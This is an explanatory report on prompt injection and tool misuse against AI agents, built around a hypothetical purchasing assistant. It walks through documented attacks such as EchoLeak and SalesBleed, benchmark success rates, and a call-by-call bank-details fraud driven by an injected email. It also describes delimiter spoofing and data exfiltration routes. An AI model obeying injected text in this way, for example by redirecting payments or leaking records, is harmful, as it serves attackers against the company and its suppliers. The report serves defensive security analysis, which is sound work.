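# Security threats to AI systems at inference time and their place in existing security programmes

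## Deployed AI systems and the checks a security programme already runs

An inference-time attack changes what an AI system does while people are using it, through the text, data and software tools the system handles. Inference time is the period when a trained model produces outputs. The attacker doesn't need a bug in the program or a mistake in the cloud settings. Someone outside the company can write a message or edit a web page that the system reads in its ordinary work, and the text can make the system act for the attacker instead of the company. Companies that deploy AI usually have a security programme already, but most of these programmes developed around source code, cloud configuration, user accounts, outgoing data, logs and written rules. Whether one of their checks catches an inference-time attack depends largely on where the check sits on a request's path through the system.

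### A purchasing assistant and the path of one request

These systems are built around a large language model, a program that only receives a sequence of text and produces a continuation. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it choose and carry out actions in several steps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance many security programmes follow, describes agents similarly. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as consisting of at least one generative model and the "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools.

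In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer gives its purchasing department an assistant that reads supplier emails, looks up orders, edits supplier records, prepares payments and sends email. The assistant does each of these through a tool, a function in ordinary software that the model can call, and each tool uses a permission that the company granted.

| Tool | Permission behind it | Outside text it can bring in |
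|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Read every message in the purchasing mailbox | Anything that anyone sends to the address |
| Look up order | Read the order database, for all suppliers | Delivery notes and comments that suppliers typed in |
| Edit supplier record | Change any field, including contact, address and bank account | None |
| Prepare payment | Create a payment in the finance system, for a finance employee to release | None |
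| Send email | Write from the purchasing address to any recipient | None directly, though replies arrive in the mailbox |

The scaffolding runs under a single service account (an account that belongs to a program rather than a person), which holds all five permissions. A purchasing clerk would have much the same permissions, and the assistant would be of little use without them, since suppliers move and change banks. The scaffolding also saves short notes on each supplier at the end of a session and loads them at the start of the next.

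An employee now types a request to check this morning's invoice from the packaging supplier against the order, prepare the payment, and tell the supplier when to expect it.

The scaffolding first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one output. At this point the context contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, the saved notes on the packaging supplier and the employee's request. The scaffolding passes all of this to the model as one sequence.

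The model returns text. Because the invoice is not yet in the context, the text will probably be a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here, it would name the mail-reading tool and specify the supplier and today's date. The text alone has no effect outside the model. The scaffolding parses it, checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, and executes the call with ordinary code, using the service account's credentials. The mail server sends back the supplier's message, and the scaffolding appends it to the context and runs the model again.

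The job takes four tool calls (read the mail, look up the order, prepare the payment, send the reply) and five runs of the model, the last of which produces the answer to the employee. The supplier's email is in the context from the second run onward, so it is part of the input when the model picks an order number to look up, fills in the amount and account for the payment, and writes the reply.

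Outside data enters this loop mainly through tool results, and the mailbox is the most exposed source because the company does not control who writes to it. Less obviously, the order database contains comments from suppliers, and the saved notes may summarise an email from last month. If the company connects tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets agents discover and call tools on separate servers, the tool descriptions in the context may also come from another firm.

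The scaffolding, rather than the model, holds the passwords and keys, and the order database and the finance system receive correctly formed requests from a valid account. But the model's output determines how the scaffolding uses its authority, and the model reads text written by strangers. When the model acts on untrusted text in its context as an instruction, the attack is a prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through content that the system reads, such as an email.

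*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI, traces many inference-time attacks to four common practices in building AI applications, all of which the purchasing assistant uses. Its developer steers the model with instructions in the context, which also carries the data. Its scaffolding adds third-party material to the context at runtime. Other software acts on the model's output, at some steps with no human in between. The results of those actions return to the model as further input, which makes the system an agent. A company could drop any one of these practices, but it would lose some of what it bought the assistant to do.

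### What the existing programme examines, and when

In its request for information, NIST separates the risks that agents share with other software, such as exploitable flaws in authentication or memory management, from those that come from the model inside them. Security teams built their programmes for the shared risks. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, covers all kinds of information systems, and a company will probably have most of the following controls in place before it deploys the purchasing assistant.

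Static application security testing (SAST) is an automated search of source code for flaws. It runs before release, often each time a programmer submits a change. A typical tool follows data through the program and reports problems such as text from a web form reaching a database query without any cleaning. In the purchasing assistant, it would examine the scaffolding and the five tool functions. It would treat the system prompt as a string of characters in a file, and it could not examine the supplier's email, which does not exist yet when the scan runs.

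Software composition analysis (SCA) covers the code that the company did not write. It lists the libraries the program depends on, with their versions, and compares the list with databases of known vulnerabilities. Teams run it when they build the program and again as new vulnerabilities are disclosed. If the library that extracts text from PDF invoices has a published flaw, SCA should report it. Security teams refer to SAST and SCA together as code scanning.

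After deployment, cloud security posture management (CSPM) tools check the infrastructure. They read the configuration and permissions in a company's cloud accounts, at intervals or after each change, compare them with rules and report deviations. Typical findings are a storage folder open to the internet, a database without encryption, or a service account with administrator rights that nobody needs. For the purchasing assistant, a CSPM tool could check where the order database can be reached from and which cloud permissions the service account holds. It would probably not flag the right to edit supplier records, because the company granted that right on purpose.

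Identity and access management (IAM) checks each call as it is made. It establishes which account is calling and whether that account may perform the operation on the resource, sometimes with conditions such as the network of origin or the time of day. When the scaffolding submits a change to a supplier's bank account, the IAM system confirms that the service account is genuine and has permission, then allows the call without considering the text that led to it.

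Data loss prevention (DLP) also works in real time. It inspects the content of emails, uploads and file transfers leaving the company and blocks or flags any that match a rule, such as those containing payment card numbers or documents labelled confidential. It would inspect the assistant's replies to suppliers as it would a clerk's, checking the wording, the attachments and perhaps the recipient's domain. It does not inspect changes to a supplier record, because no data leaves the company.

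Central log analysis happens seconds or weeks after an event. The mail server, database, identity system and finance system each keep records of their activity. A central system, often a security information and event management (SIEM) product, collects these records and applies rules that raise an alert when, for example, a login from an unusual country is followed by a large download. NIST has long-standing guidance on log management (SP 800-92) and incident response (SP 800-61). According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update SP 800-61 for AI and examine how monitoring and logging practices should change, which could lead to updates to SP 800-92 or additional resources for it. One reason is that conventional network, endpoint and identity monitoring may not capture prompt injection, a concern that ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response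 and Security Gaps* lists among the results of a May 2026 NIST workshop.

Policy and audit are the slowest part of the programme. A policy may require that a second employee confirm any change of bank details by telephone, or that a committee approve each new AI system before anyone uses it. Auditors later check a sample of records against the rule, perhaps once a year. Policy-only governance relies on written rules, approvals and audits alone, with no technical mechanism that enforces them on each action. The telephone rule binds the purchasing clerks, who know about it and can lose their jobs for breaking it, but the assistant's edit tool does not enforce the call unless someone builds that in.

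So far, NIST has extended security programmes of this kind without changing their structure. Its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a preliminary draft of guidelines for managing the cybersecurity risk of AI systems. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the core of the draft is a set of tables organised under the six functions of the existing Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), with AI-specific considerations for each function and a proposed priority from 1 to 3 for every subcategory. Only one of the draft's three focus areas concerns the security of AI systems themselves; the others cover using AI for defence and attackers who use AI. A company can thus file the purchasing assistant under headings it already has. This probably helps with budgets and responsibilities, but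 the company could fully staff a heading such as "detect" and still have no tool there that examines the assistant's context.

### How NIST classifies the attacks

For the attacks themselves NIST keeps a separate vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to the older cybersecurity taxonomies, and classify those that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of the models. The first edition dates from January 2024. The 2025 edition added a section on agents, as SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* noted at the time, and agents have since moved to the centre. Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft with Vassilev, Oprea and two further co-authors, is open for comment from 9 November to 18 December 2026 as SP 2400-102. It retains the life-cycle stage of an attack and the attacker's goals,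 capabilities and knowledge as its dimensions. In its announcement NIST (2026) described the draft as focused on agentic systems, with a new index for the attacks on them. (The draft's abstract has "SI systems" where the earlier edition had "AI systems", because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.)

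The 2025 edition supplies the definitions of the classes. For generative systems Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four goals:

- Availability breakdown: the attacker disrupts other users' timely access to the system. An email that sends the purchasing assistant into an endless series of order lookups would do this.
- Integrity violation: the attacker makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce output that suits the attacker, such as a payment to the wrong account.
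- Privacy compromise: the attacker obtains restricted information, for example another supplier's prices in a reply from the assistant.
- Misuse enablement: the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner placed on its use. Here the culprit may well be an employee with a legitimate login.

The main distinction by stage is between attacks on training and attacks on the model in use. Training attacks include data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training samples, sometimes to affect only particular queries, and model poisoning, in which the attacker offers others a maliciously built model. Inference-time attacks include direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the user, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker alters a resource that the system will take in. Direct prompting includes jailbreaks, which defeat the model's restrictions, and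 can also be used to extract the system prompt. Attackers who can query a deployed model may also try to recover its training data or details of the model itself.

Backdoor attacks span both training and inference. The attacker plants a trigger word or phrase during training, and the effect appears only when someone submits the trigger to the deployed model. An inference-time control may therefore encounter the effects of an attack that began months earlier, in training data that someone else collected.

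The taxonomy's list of attacker capabilities is perhaps more useful to the owner of a purchasing assistant than its list of goals, because it shows who could attempt which attacks. People who can place text where a model developer will collect it have some control of the training data, and whoever supplies or fine-tunes the model has control of the model. The purchasing staff have query access, the ability to submit requests. Everyone who can email the purchasing department has what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, the ability to modify documents or pages that the model will take in at runtime. Resource control is by far the easiest of the four to obtain, and it is the capability behind indirect prompt injection, which the taxonomy's index lists under availability, integrity and privacy.

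*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines "uninstructed" actions as those that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take. Actions that result from an adversary's prompt injection therefore count as instructed.

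## Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because of how language models produce text, so every assistant built on one is vulnerable to it, however carefully the company writes the surrounding software.

### How data becomes an instruction

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The serving software turns the whole context into a list of tokens, and the model computes P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. The software picks one, adds it to the list and repeats the computation until the answer or tool call is complete. The formula has no variable for who wrote each token.

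Developers mark where the system prompt ends and where a tool result begins, and they train the model to give the system prompt priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is a learned tendency. An email asking the purchasing assistant to change a bank account will usually have no effect, but nobody can rule out in advance that some wording would work.

*AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated testing of agents, defines the problem more formally, with the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. Here s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is data such as retrieved documents, tool results and memory. The model should follow s and u but not any instructions in d. An indirect injection is text x that an attacker plants in d and that the model obeys, against the wishes of the developer or the user. Although the definition separates s, u and d, the computation above receives them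 joined together.

*New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how researchers at Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft put punctuation-like characters into fields that an attacker controls. Models often mistook these characters for the delimiters that separate parts of their input, and so read them as real structure, such as an extra email or tool result. Models sometimes accepted even inexact substitutes for the real delimiter, such as a curly quotation mark or a dollar sign, which a conventional parser would have treated as ordinary text.

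The researchers call their attack agent data injection because the planted text need not contain an instruction. If the purchasing assistant misreads who sent an email, it can carry out the employee's request exactly as asked and still pay the wrong person. A defence that looks for hidden commands would find none. The attack falls slightly outside the definition of prompt injection but has the same cause.

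### The comparison with SQL injection

Database programmers had a similar problem, called SQL injection, and found a fix for it. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose the assistant's order-lookup tool builds each command by pasting a supplier's name into a line of SQL. The database receives one string and uses the punctuation to determine where the name ends. If an attacker registers a supplier name containing suitable punctuation, the name ends early, and the database parses the rest as part of the command and executes the result with the tool's permissions.

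A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command before the database receives the name. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs, and the database parses it. The program then sends the name separately, and the database uses it only as a value to compare with the names in its records. An attacker can put any characters into the name, but it cannot become a command because the database does not parse it.

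A language model has no such placeholder. The system prompt, the request and the email all go through the same computation, and the model determines what to do only after all of them have arrived. A database can also look up a supplier's name without understanding it, whereas the company bought the purchasing assistant to interpret emails and act on what they contain. Some designs fix the plan before the model sees any outside data, which makes them less flexible. These designs belong with the limits on a manipulated agent.

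David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the resemblance between the two attacks is dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect an equivalent fix. Developers can try to detect injections, train models to prioritise instructions over data, or mark the data for the model. He argues that these methods all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, so prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

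David C instead compares prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks a program's privileges gets the program to use them on their behalf. In the classical version, the program can prevent this by checking the rights of whoever made the request. The purchasing assistant's model cannot do this reliably, because a request from the employee and a request in the supplier's email are both just tokens in its context. He therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A designer should assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to the model's tools, and should use ordinary software to limit what those tools can do. If the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use of a language model.

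In the worst case, anyone who can email the manufacturer's purchasing department can edit any supplier record and prepare any payment. The only remaining check is the finance employee who releases payments.

The argument concerns current language models, and David C hedges it with "may" and "a good chance". It would not apply to a future architecture that tracked where each token came from and enforced the difference. A more practical objection is that security teams already accept many risks they can't remove, such as employees falling for fraudulent emails, and that a model which almost never followed an injection might be good enough. The strength of this objection depends on the success rates below, and on whether they hold when an attacker can keep trying. A low success rate in a test doesn't guarantee protection against attacks nobody has thought of yet, as a parameterised query does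 for database inputs.

David C also warns that companies are now adding language models to their applications much as they once added SQL to their websites. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked only around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites and few of them had defences.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. At first the term mostly described users typing instructions that overrode the developer's. Greshake and others described the indirect form in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), with attacks on Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot, according to the security site SnailSploit. In David C's example, a job candidate with no access to a recruiter's CV-scoring system includes hidden text in a CV telling the system to approve the application.

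In a direct injection, the user is the attacker. For example, a purchasing clerk might persuade the company's assistant to ignore its system prompt and show a colleague's salary data, which makes the company the victim. In an indirect injection, the user is innocent and may be the victim. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when the target is an agent.

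Jailbreaking refers to the attacker's aim of defeating the model's restrictions, such as its refusal to help with weapons. The clerk who gets the purchasing assistant to write malware has jailbroken it. An indirect injection can cause harm without defeating any of these restrictions. Updating a bank account is an ordinary task for this assistant, but it causes harm when an attacker requests it. Some writers treat direct injection and jailbreaking as the same thing.

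OWASP, a non-profit organisation whose lists of software risks are widely used, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. It also maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of risks for agents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The overlap is large because an attacker whose text the model follows can cause different kinds of harm, depending on the tools and data the model can reach.

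### Two attacks on commercial assistants

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's mail and files. The security team Aim Labs disclosed the flaw in June 2025, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of vulnerabilities. The attack started with an email that the recipient did not have to open. The attacker worded the email as advice to a human reader, which helped it get past Microsoft's filter for injections.

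When Copilot later loaded the email into its context alongside internal material, the planted instructions led it to put some of that material into the web address of an image in its answer. The user's browser fetched the image automatically, and the request carried the data out through a Microsoft service that the page's security settings trusted. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The blog Hive Security lists OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams files among the data an attacker could reach, and rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

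A later case, SalesBleed, worked the same way in Salesforce Agentforce, a platform for agents that work on customer records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reports that researchers at Zenity Labs, part of a security firm, entered instructions into a public web form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. Salesforce stored the text as a customer record. When an agent processed the record during normal work, it followed the instructions, queried other accounts and collected company names and deal sizes. The data left in requests to the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses, and so bypassed Salesforce's control on outgoing links. The attacker did not need to log in or get the victim to click on anything.

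Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, and by 18 August Salesforce had stopped the attack by closing the gap in its link control. The fix blocked the route by which data left, but agents with the same setup still read text that strangers type into forms. Zenity's researchers noted that any agent that reads outside records, displays links or images and can query sensitive data could be exploited to steal data in the same way.

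### How often attacks succeed against current models

Developers publish some prompt injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic tested prompt injection for its system card on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the main figures. They come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI safety testing firm. In December 2026, Gray Swan opened a public record of its results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the tracker's injection results.

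*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 web tasks, starting each time with a fixed injection. If that injection failed, the attacking software revised it in response to what the agent did, for up to 64 attempts in all.

| Test | Attempts | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 5 card | 1 | Opus 5 0.2%; Opus 4.8 0.5% |
| The same benchmark | Up to 15 | Opus 5 2.0%; Mythos 5 2.6%; Opus 4.8 5.5%; Sonnet 5 5.9%; Muse Spark 16.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0%; GPT-5.5 20.8% |
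| Gray Swan tracker | Up to 15 | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%; Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |
| *BrowseSafe++*, fixed injections | 1 | 0.49% to 4.00% across seven agents |
| *BrowseSafe++*, revised injections | Up to 64 | Sonnet 5 30.66%; GPT-5.5 65.23%; the other five 78.81% to 95.41% |

The best models have become better at resisting prompt injection. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single strong attack from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, and that the model was ahead of its competitors. Models differ greatly in their resistance, so a company that hosts an open model such as Nemotron for its purchasing assistant, with no further protection, would face a different problem from one that uses Opus 5.

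Even low success rates can be useful to an attacker. At a rate of 0.2%, someone who sends one email to each of a thousand purchasing assistants could expect about two to comply, if the benchmark's attacks are typical of real ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own browser software. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and attackers don't choose their attacks at random. According to the same article, OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

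People are still good at finding new attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition that Gray Swan ran with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Participants had to make an AI agent do something harmful without the user noticing. According to Gray Swan, 464 participants made over 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

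### Why the rates do not compare

The table gives Sonnet 5 rates of 5.9% on one test and 30.66% on another, and GPT-5.5 rates of 20.8% and 65.23%. Sonnet 5 does better than GPT-5.5 on both tests, but both models' rates are much higher on the second.

The number of attempts accounts for part of the gap. Against Opus 4.5, the success rate rose from 4.7% for one attempt to 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and a hundred 99%. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that some scenarios resist nearly every attack in the set while others fail within a few attempts. The rate for one attempt therefore does not determine the rate for a hundred, and a robustness figure means little without the number of attempts. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust against indirect injection and 99.99% robust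 against direct injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). This means that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. That result would be much worse than Opus 5's if each attack was a single attempt, but close to it if each was a series of fifteen.

Revising an attack after it fails matters at least as much as repeating it. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li ran 21 scenarios in which a model played the attacker and changed its approach after each reply. When they scored only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was 0 to 1%. Most published rates still come from fixed sets of injections, as *AutoPI* points out, which measure resistance to attacks that already exist. CAISI's own experiments on agent hijacking led it to call for adaptive evaluations. OpenAI reported in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used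 robustness tests, so a near-perfect score on one of them may no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

Tests also differ in what they count as success. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 40.57% of tasks, while attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded in 7.90%. With the purchasing assistant, the first kind of attack could give the employee a wrong delivery date, and the second could alter a bank account. The scoring method also affects the measured success rate. For the same kind of attack, *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, found an average success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the outcomes and 15.4% when a rule-based check did.

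Some prompt injection tests measure a model alone, while others measure a whole product. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested Gemini 4 Argon and other models with up to 320 attempts per scenario, with Google's safety classifiers and its injection defences outside the model switched off. This is sensible for studying the model, but Google's customers would normally use it with those protections on. VentureBeat reported a 31% hijack rate for Anthropic's browser agent before its safeguards engaged, and found that four major developers use different benchmarks and documents to disclose injection results.

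The attacking software can also bias results in favour of one model. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions with newly written injections. The report advises caution in comparing models because Gray Swan had trained the attacking model against Claude models, and because a session recorded with one model can unfold oddly when another takes over. One remedy is to vary only one factor while still letting the attack adapt, as Salbego (2026) did with 14 models in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*. A company choosing a model for its purchasing assistant would learn more from attacking its own prototype than from comparing percentages across system cards.

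### Attacks outside the laboratory

In April 2026 Google published a study that searched the public web for prompt injections. It used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly from static sites such as blogs and forums. The researchers first looked for typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Most of these matches were articles about prompt injection, so the researchers then used a model to check whether each passage was out of place on its page, and people reviewed what was left.

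Much of what remained was mild. Some site owners asked AI systems to change their tone as a joke, or to add useful context to summaries. Others tried to get their business recommended over its competitors, or to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several were meant to delete the files on the reader's machine. Google thought the deletion attempt it examined was unlikely to work, and found few of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

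The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase shows growing interest but not how common the attacks are.

The security firm Forcepoint looked for live examples in the same period and described ten. One contained a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and full instructions for an agent to make the payment (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*). Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling. By July another security firm, Zscaler, had found two campaigns that tried to steer agents into fraudulent payments. In Zscaler's own tests, 4 of 26 models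 paid (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

This evidence gives some support to the view that the prominent cases are still mostly demonstrations. Researchers discovered EchoLeak and SalesBleed and reported them to the vendors, and the highest success rates come from benchmarks. The web studies counted planted text, which is evidence of attempted attacks but not of any agent following the instructions. Forcepoint and Zscaler sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in the threat. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's 2026 report on agent security links nearly every category of agent risk to recorded vulnerabilities, vendor advisories or breach reports. But a vulnerability can be recorded without an attack having occurred, and some of the most serious incidents in that account began with stolen credentials or malicious software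 packages.

The public record is probably a poor guide to how many attacks have succeeded. A web archive contains no private email, and a thief would send an injection to the purchasing assistant's mailbox. Google's search also relied on known phrases and skipped most social media. Many companies would struggle to recognise an injection in their logs, because the resulting payment or record change comes from a valid account. The low sophistication of the attacks Google found is better evidence of attackers' current interest than of how difficult the attack is. Google expects that interest to grow as agents become more capable and automation makes attacks cheaper. Forcepoint's researchers tie the risk to what an agent can do. A browser assistant that can send emails or process payments is a more valuable target than one that only summarises pages.

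## Misuse of tools through permitted calls

An agent that follows an injected instruction usually does harm through a tool call. Semantic tool misuse is the use of a tool within its technical permissions for a purpose that the user or operator did not authorise. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent systems, describes it this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Such a call can pass every technical check, because the tool exists, the arguments have the right form, the credentials are valid and the account has permission.

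A tool call does not record why it was made. When an AI system updates a supplier's bank account in response to an email, the supplier database receives the same call whether the email came from a supplier that has changed banks or from a thief.

### The confused deputy in agents

Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988. His example was a compiler with permission to write to a system directory where it kept usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. A user without access to the billing file named it as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there.

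Like the compiler, the purchasing assistant acts within its own permissions. Its service account holds all five, and every call it makes is allowed. Checking those permissions therefore does not show who wanted a call made.

One response is to check the user's permissions instead. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy in these terms. If R is the set of permitted pairs of a subject and a resource, the agent is a confused deputy when

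(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to answer. An agent that acted with the employee's permissions would fail to open the database, which is the right result.

This doesn't help with the supplier's email. The clerk who asks the assistant to pay an invoice is allowed to edit supplier records, and so is the assistant, so both pairs are in R and the condition above is not met. But the assistant is carrying out the wishes of the email's author, who has no rights in the company's systems. The access check can't take the author into account because they never logged in.

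*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates two records that would be needed to decide whether to allow a tool call. One shows who passed authority to whom, from the employee through the company to the agent. The other shows where the content that led to the call came from. An ordinary identity system keeps something like the first record, but it doesn't record that a bank account number came from an email. A mailbox belongs in both records, because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers can send messages to it.

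The same failure can occur between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a version in which an agent without a permission sends a request to an agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. According to the paper, language models are particularly susceptible because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a prompt.

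Common software for building agents leaves this problem to the developer. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) distinguishes capability gating, which decides which tools an agent can call, from per-call authorisation, which decides whether a call with particular arguments may go ahead. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. By default, all three had capability gating, but none had a fixed check on argument values that would block an unapproved call. They could reject an account number in the wrong format, but not a correctly formatted one that belonged to a thief. Developers can add such a check, and Stripe's own servers, which the audit did not cover, may apply others.

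### The bank-details attack, call by call

Suppose the employee again asks the assistant to check the packaging supplier's invoice and prepare the payment. This time the invoice comes from an attacker who knows only that the two companies do business. The email uses the supplier's name, asks for payment of the outstanding order and lists a change of bank account as a step to complete first. The assistant reads the email with a call to the mail tool, which the employee's request clearly covers. The model then treats the change of account as part of its task, for the reasons that make prompt injection possible, and makes three more calls.

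1. Look up order.
   - Arguments: the packaging supplier; orders not yet paid. The database returns order 48213, for €18,400.
   - Permission: read the order database, for all suppliers.
   - What would reveal the misuse: almost nothing at this point. An honest invoice would lead to the same call. The only clue is in the earlier mail result, where the sender's address differs from the one in the supplier record, and even that disappears if the attacker has broken into the supplier's real mailbox.
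2. Edit supplier record.
   - Arguments: the packaging supplier; the bank account field; the account number from the email.
   - Permission: change any field, including the bank account.
   - What would reveal the misuse: the employee did not ask for a change of bank details, the new number appears nowhere in the context except in an outside email, and nobody has telephoned the supplier to confirm it.
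3. Prepare payment.
   - Arguments: the packaging supplier; order 48213; €18,400; the account now in the supplier record.
   - Permission: create a payment in the finance system, for a finance employee to release.
   - What would reveal the misuse: the account changed less than a minute earlier, in the same session.

The order look-up supplies the amount, so the attacker did not need to know it, and makes the payment more convincing. The finance employee who has to release the payment is the company's last human check. If they compare the amount with the order, it will match. The account will also match the supplier record, because the assistant has already changed that record to the account the attacker chose.

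No single system holds all the information that would reveal the fraud. The employee's request and the email are in the model's context, the time of the change is in the supplier database, and only the purchasing staff could know that the telephone call was never made. The finance system receives a complete payment request from a valid account. A rule outside the model could still stop the second tool call without detecting the injection.

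Criminals were sending clerks false bank details long before AI, and some clerks paid. But a clerk may remember the company's rule about telephoning the supplier, or notice that the email sounds odd. The assistant cannot telephone the supplier, and it may process hundreds of invoices in the time a clerk takes for one.

Mellafe Zuvic tested something close to this attack on a simulated payment assistant. When the injected text looked like a routine update from finance, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air each attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials. In a wider comparison, the average rate of unauthorised attempts was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 leading ones. Rates varied widely within both groups, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made no unauthorised attempts.

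Mellafe Zuvic compared crude injections with ones that presented the same action as necessary for the user's task. The second framing raised the rate from 2.7% to 45.9% for Mistral Large and from 28.3% to 100% for GLM-4.7. This is a concern for the purchasing assistant, because a change of bank account really can be a necessary step before a payment. The figures count attempts in a sandbox, not actual thefts, and come from one researcher's test cases in a paper that also proposes a control against the problem.

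### Wrong arguments and harmful combinations

The edit to the supplier record used the right tool with a wrong argument. A reviewer could at least compare the new account number with the old one, but other harmful arguments are harder to spot. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a tool, since abandoned by Anthropic, that let agents post messages in the workplace chat service Slack. Suppose an operator allows an agent to post only in one private channel. When the agent posts a link there, Slack automatically fetches the linked page to show a preview. An injection can make the agent post a link to the attacker's server with data in the web address. Slack's fetch then sends that data to the attacker, even though the message stayed in the permitted channel. EchoLeak relied on a similar automatic fetch.

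Calls that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. The purchasing assistant is allowed to look up one supplier's prices and to email another supplier. If it includes the prices in the email, it has given a competitor confidential information. *STAC* (2025) describes a method for generating such attacks automatically. A language model writes chains of two to six tool calls, in which every call before the last must look harmless alone but the whole chain must be clearly harmful.

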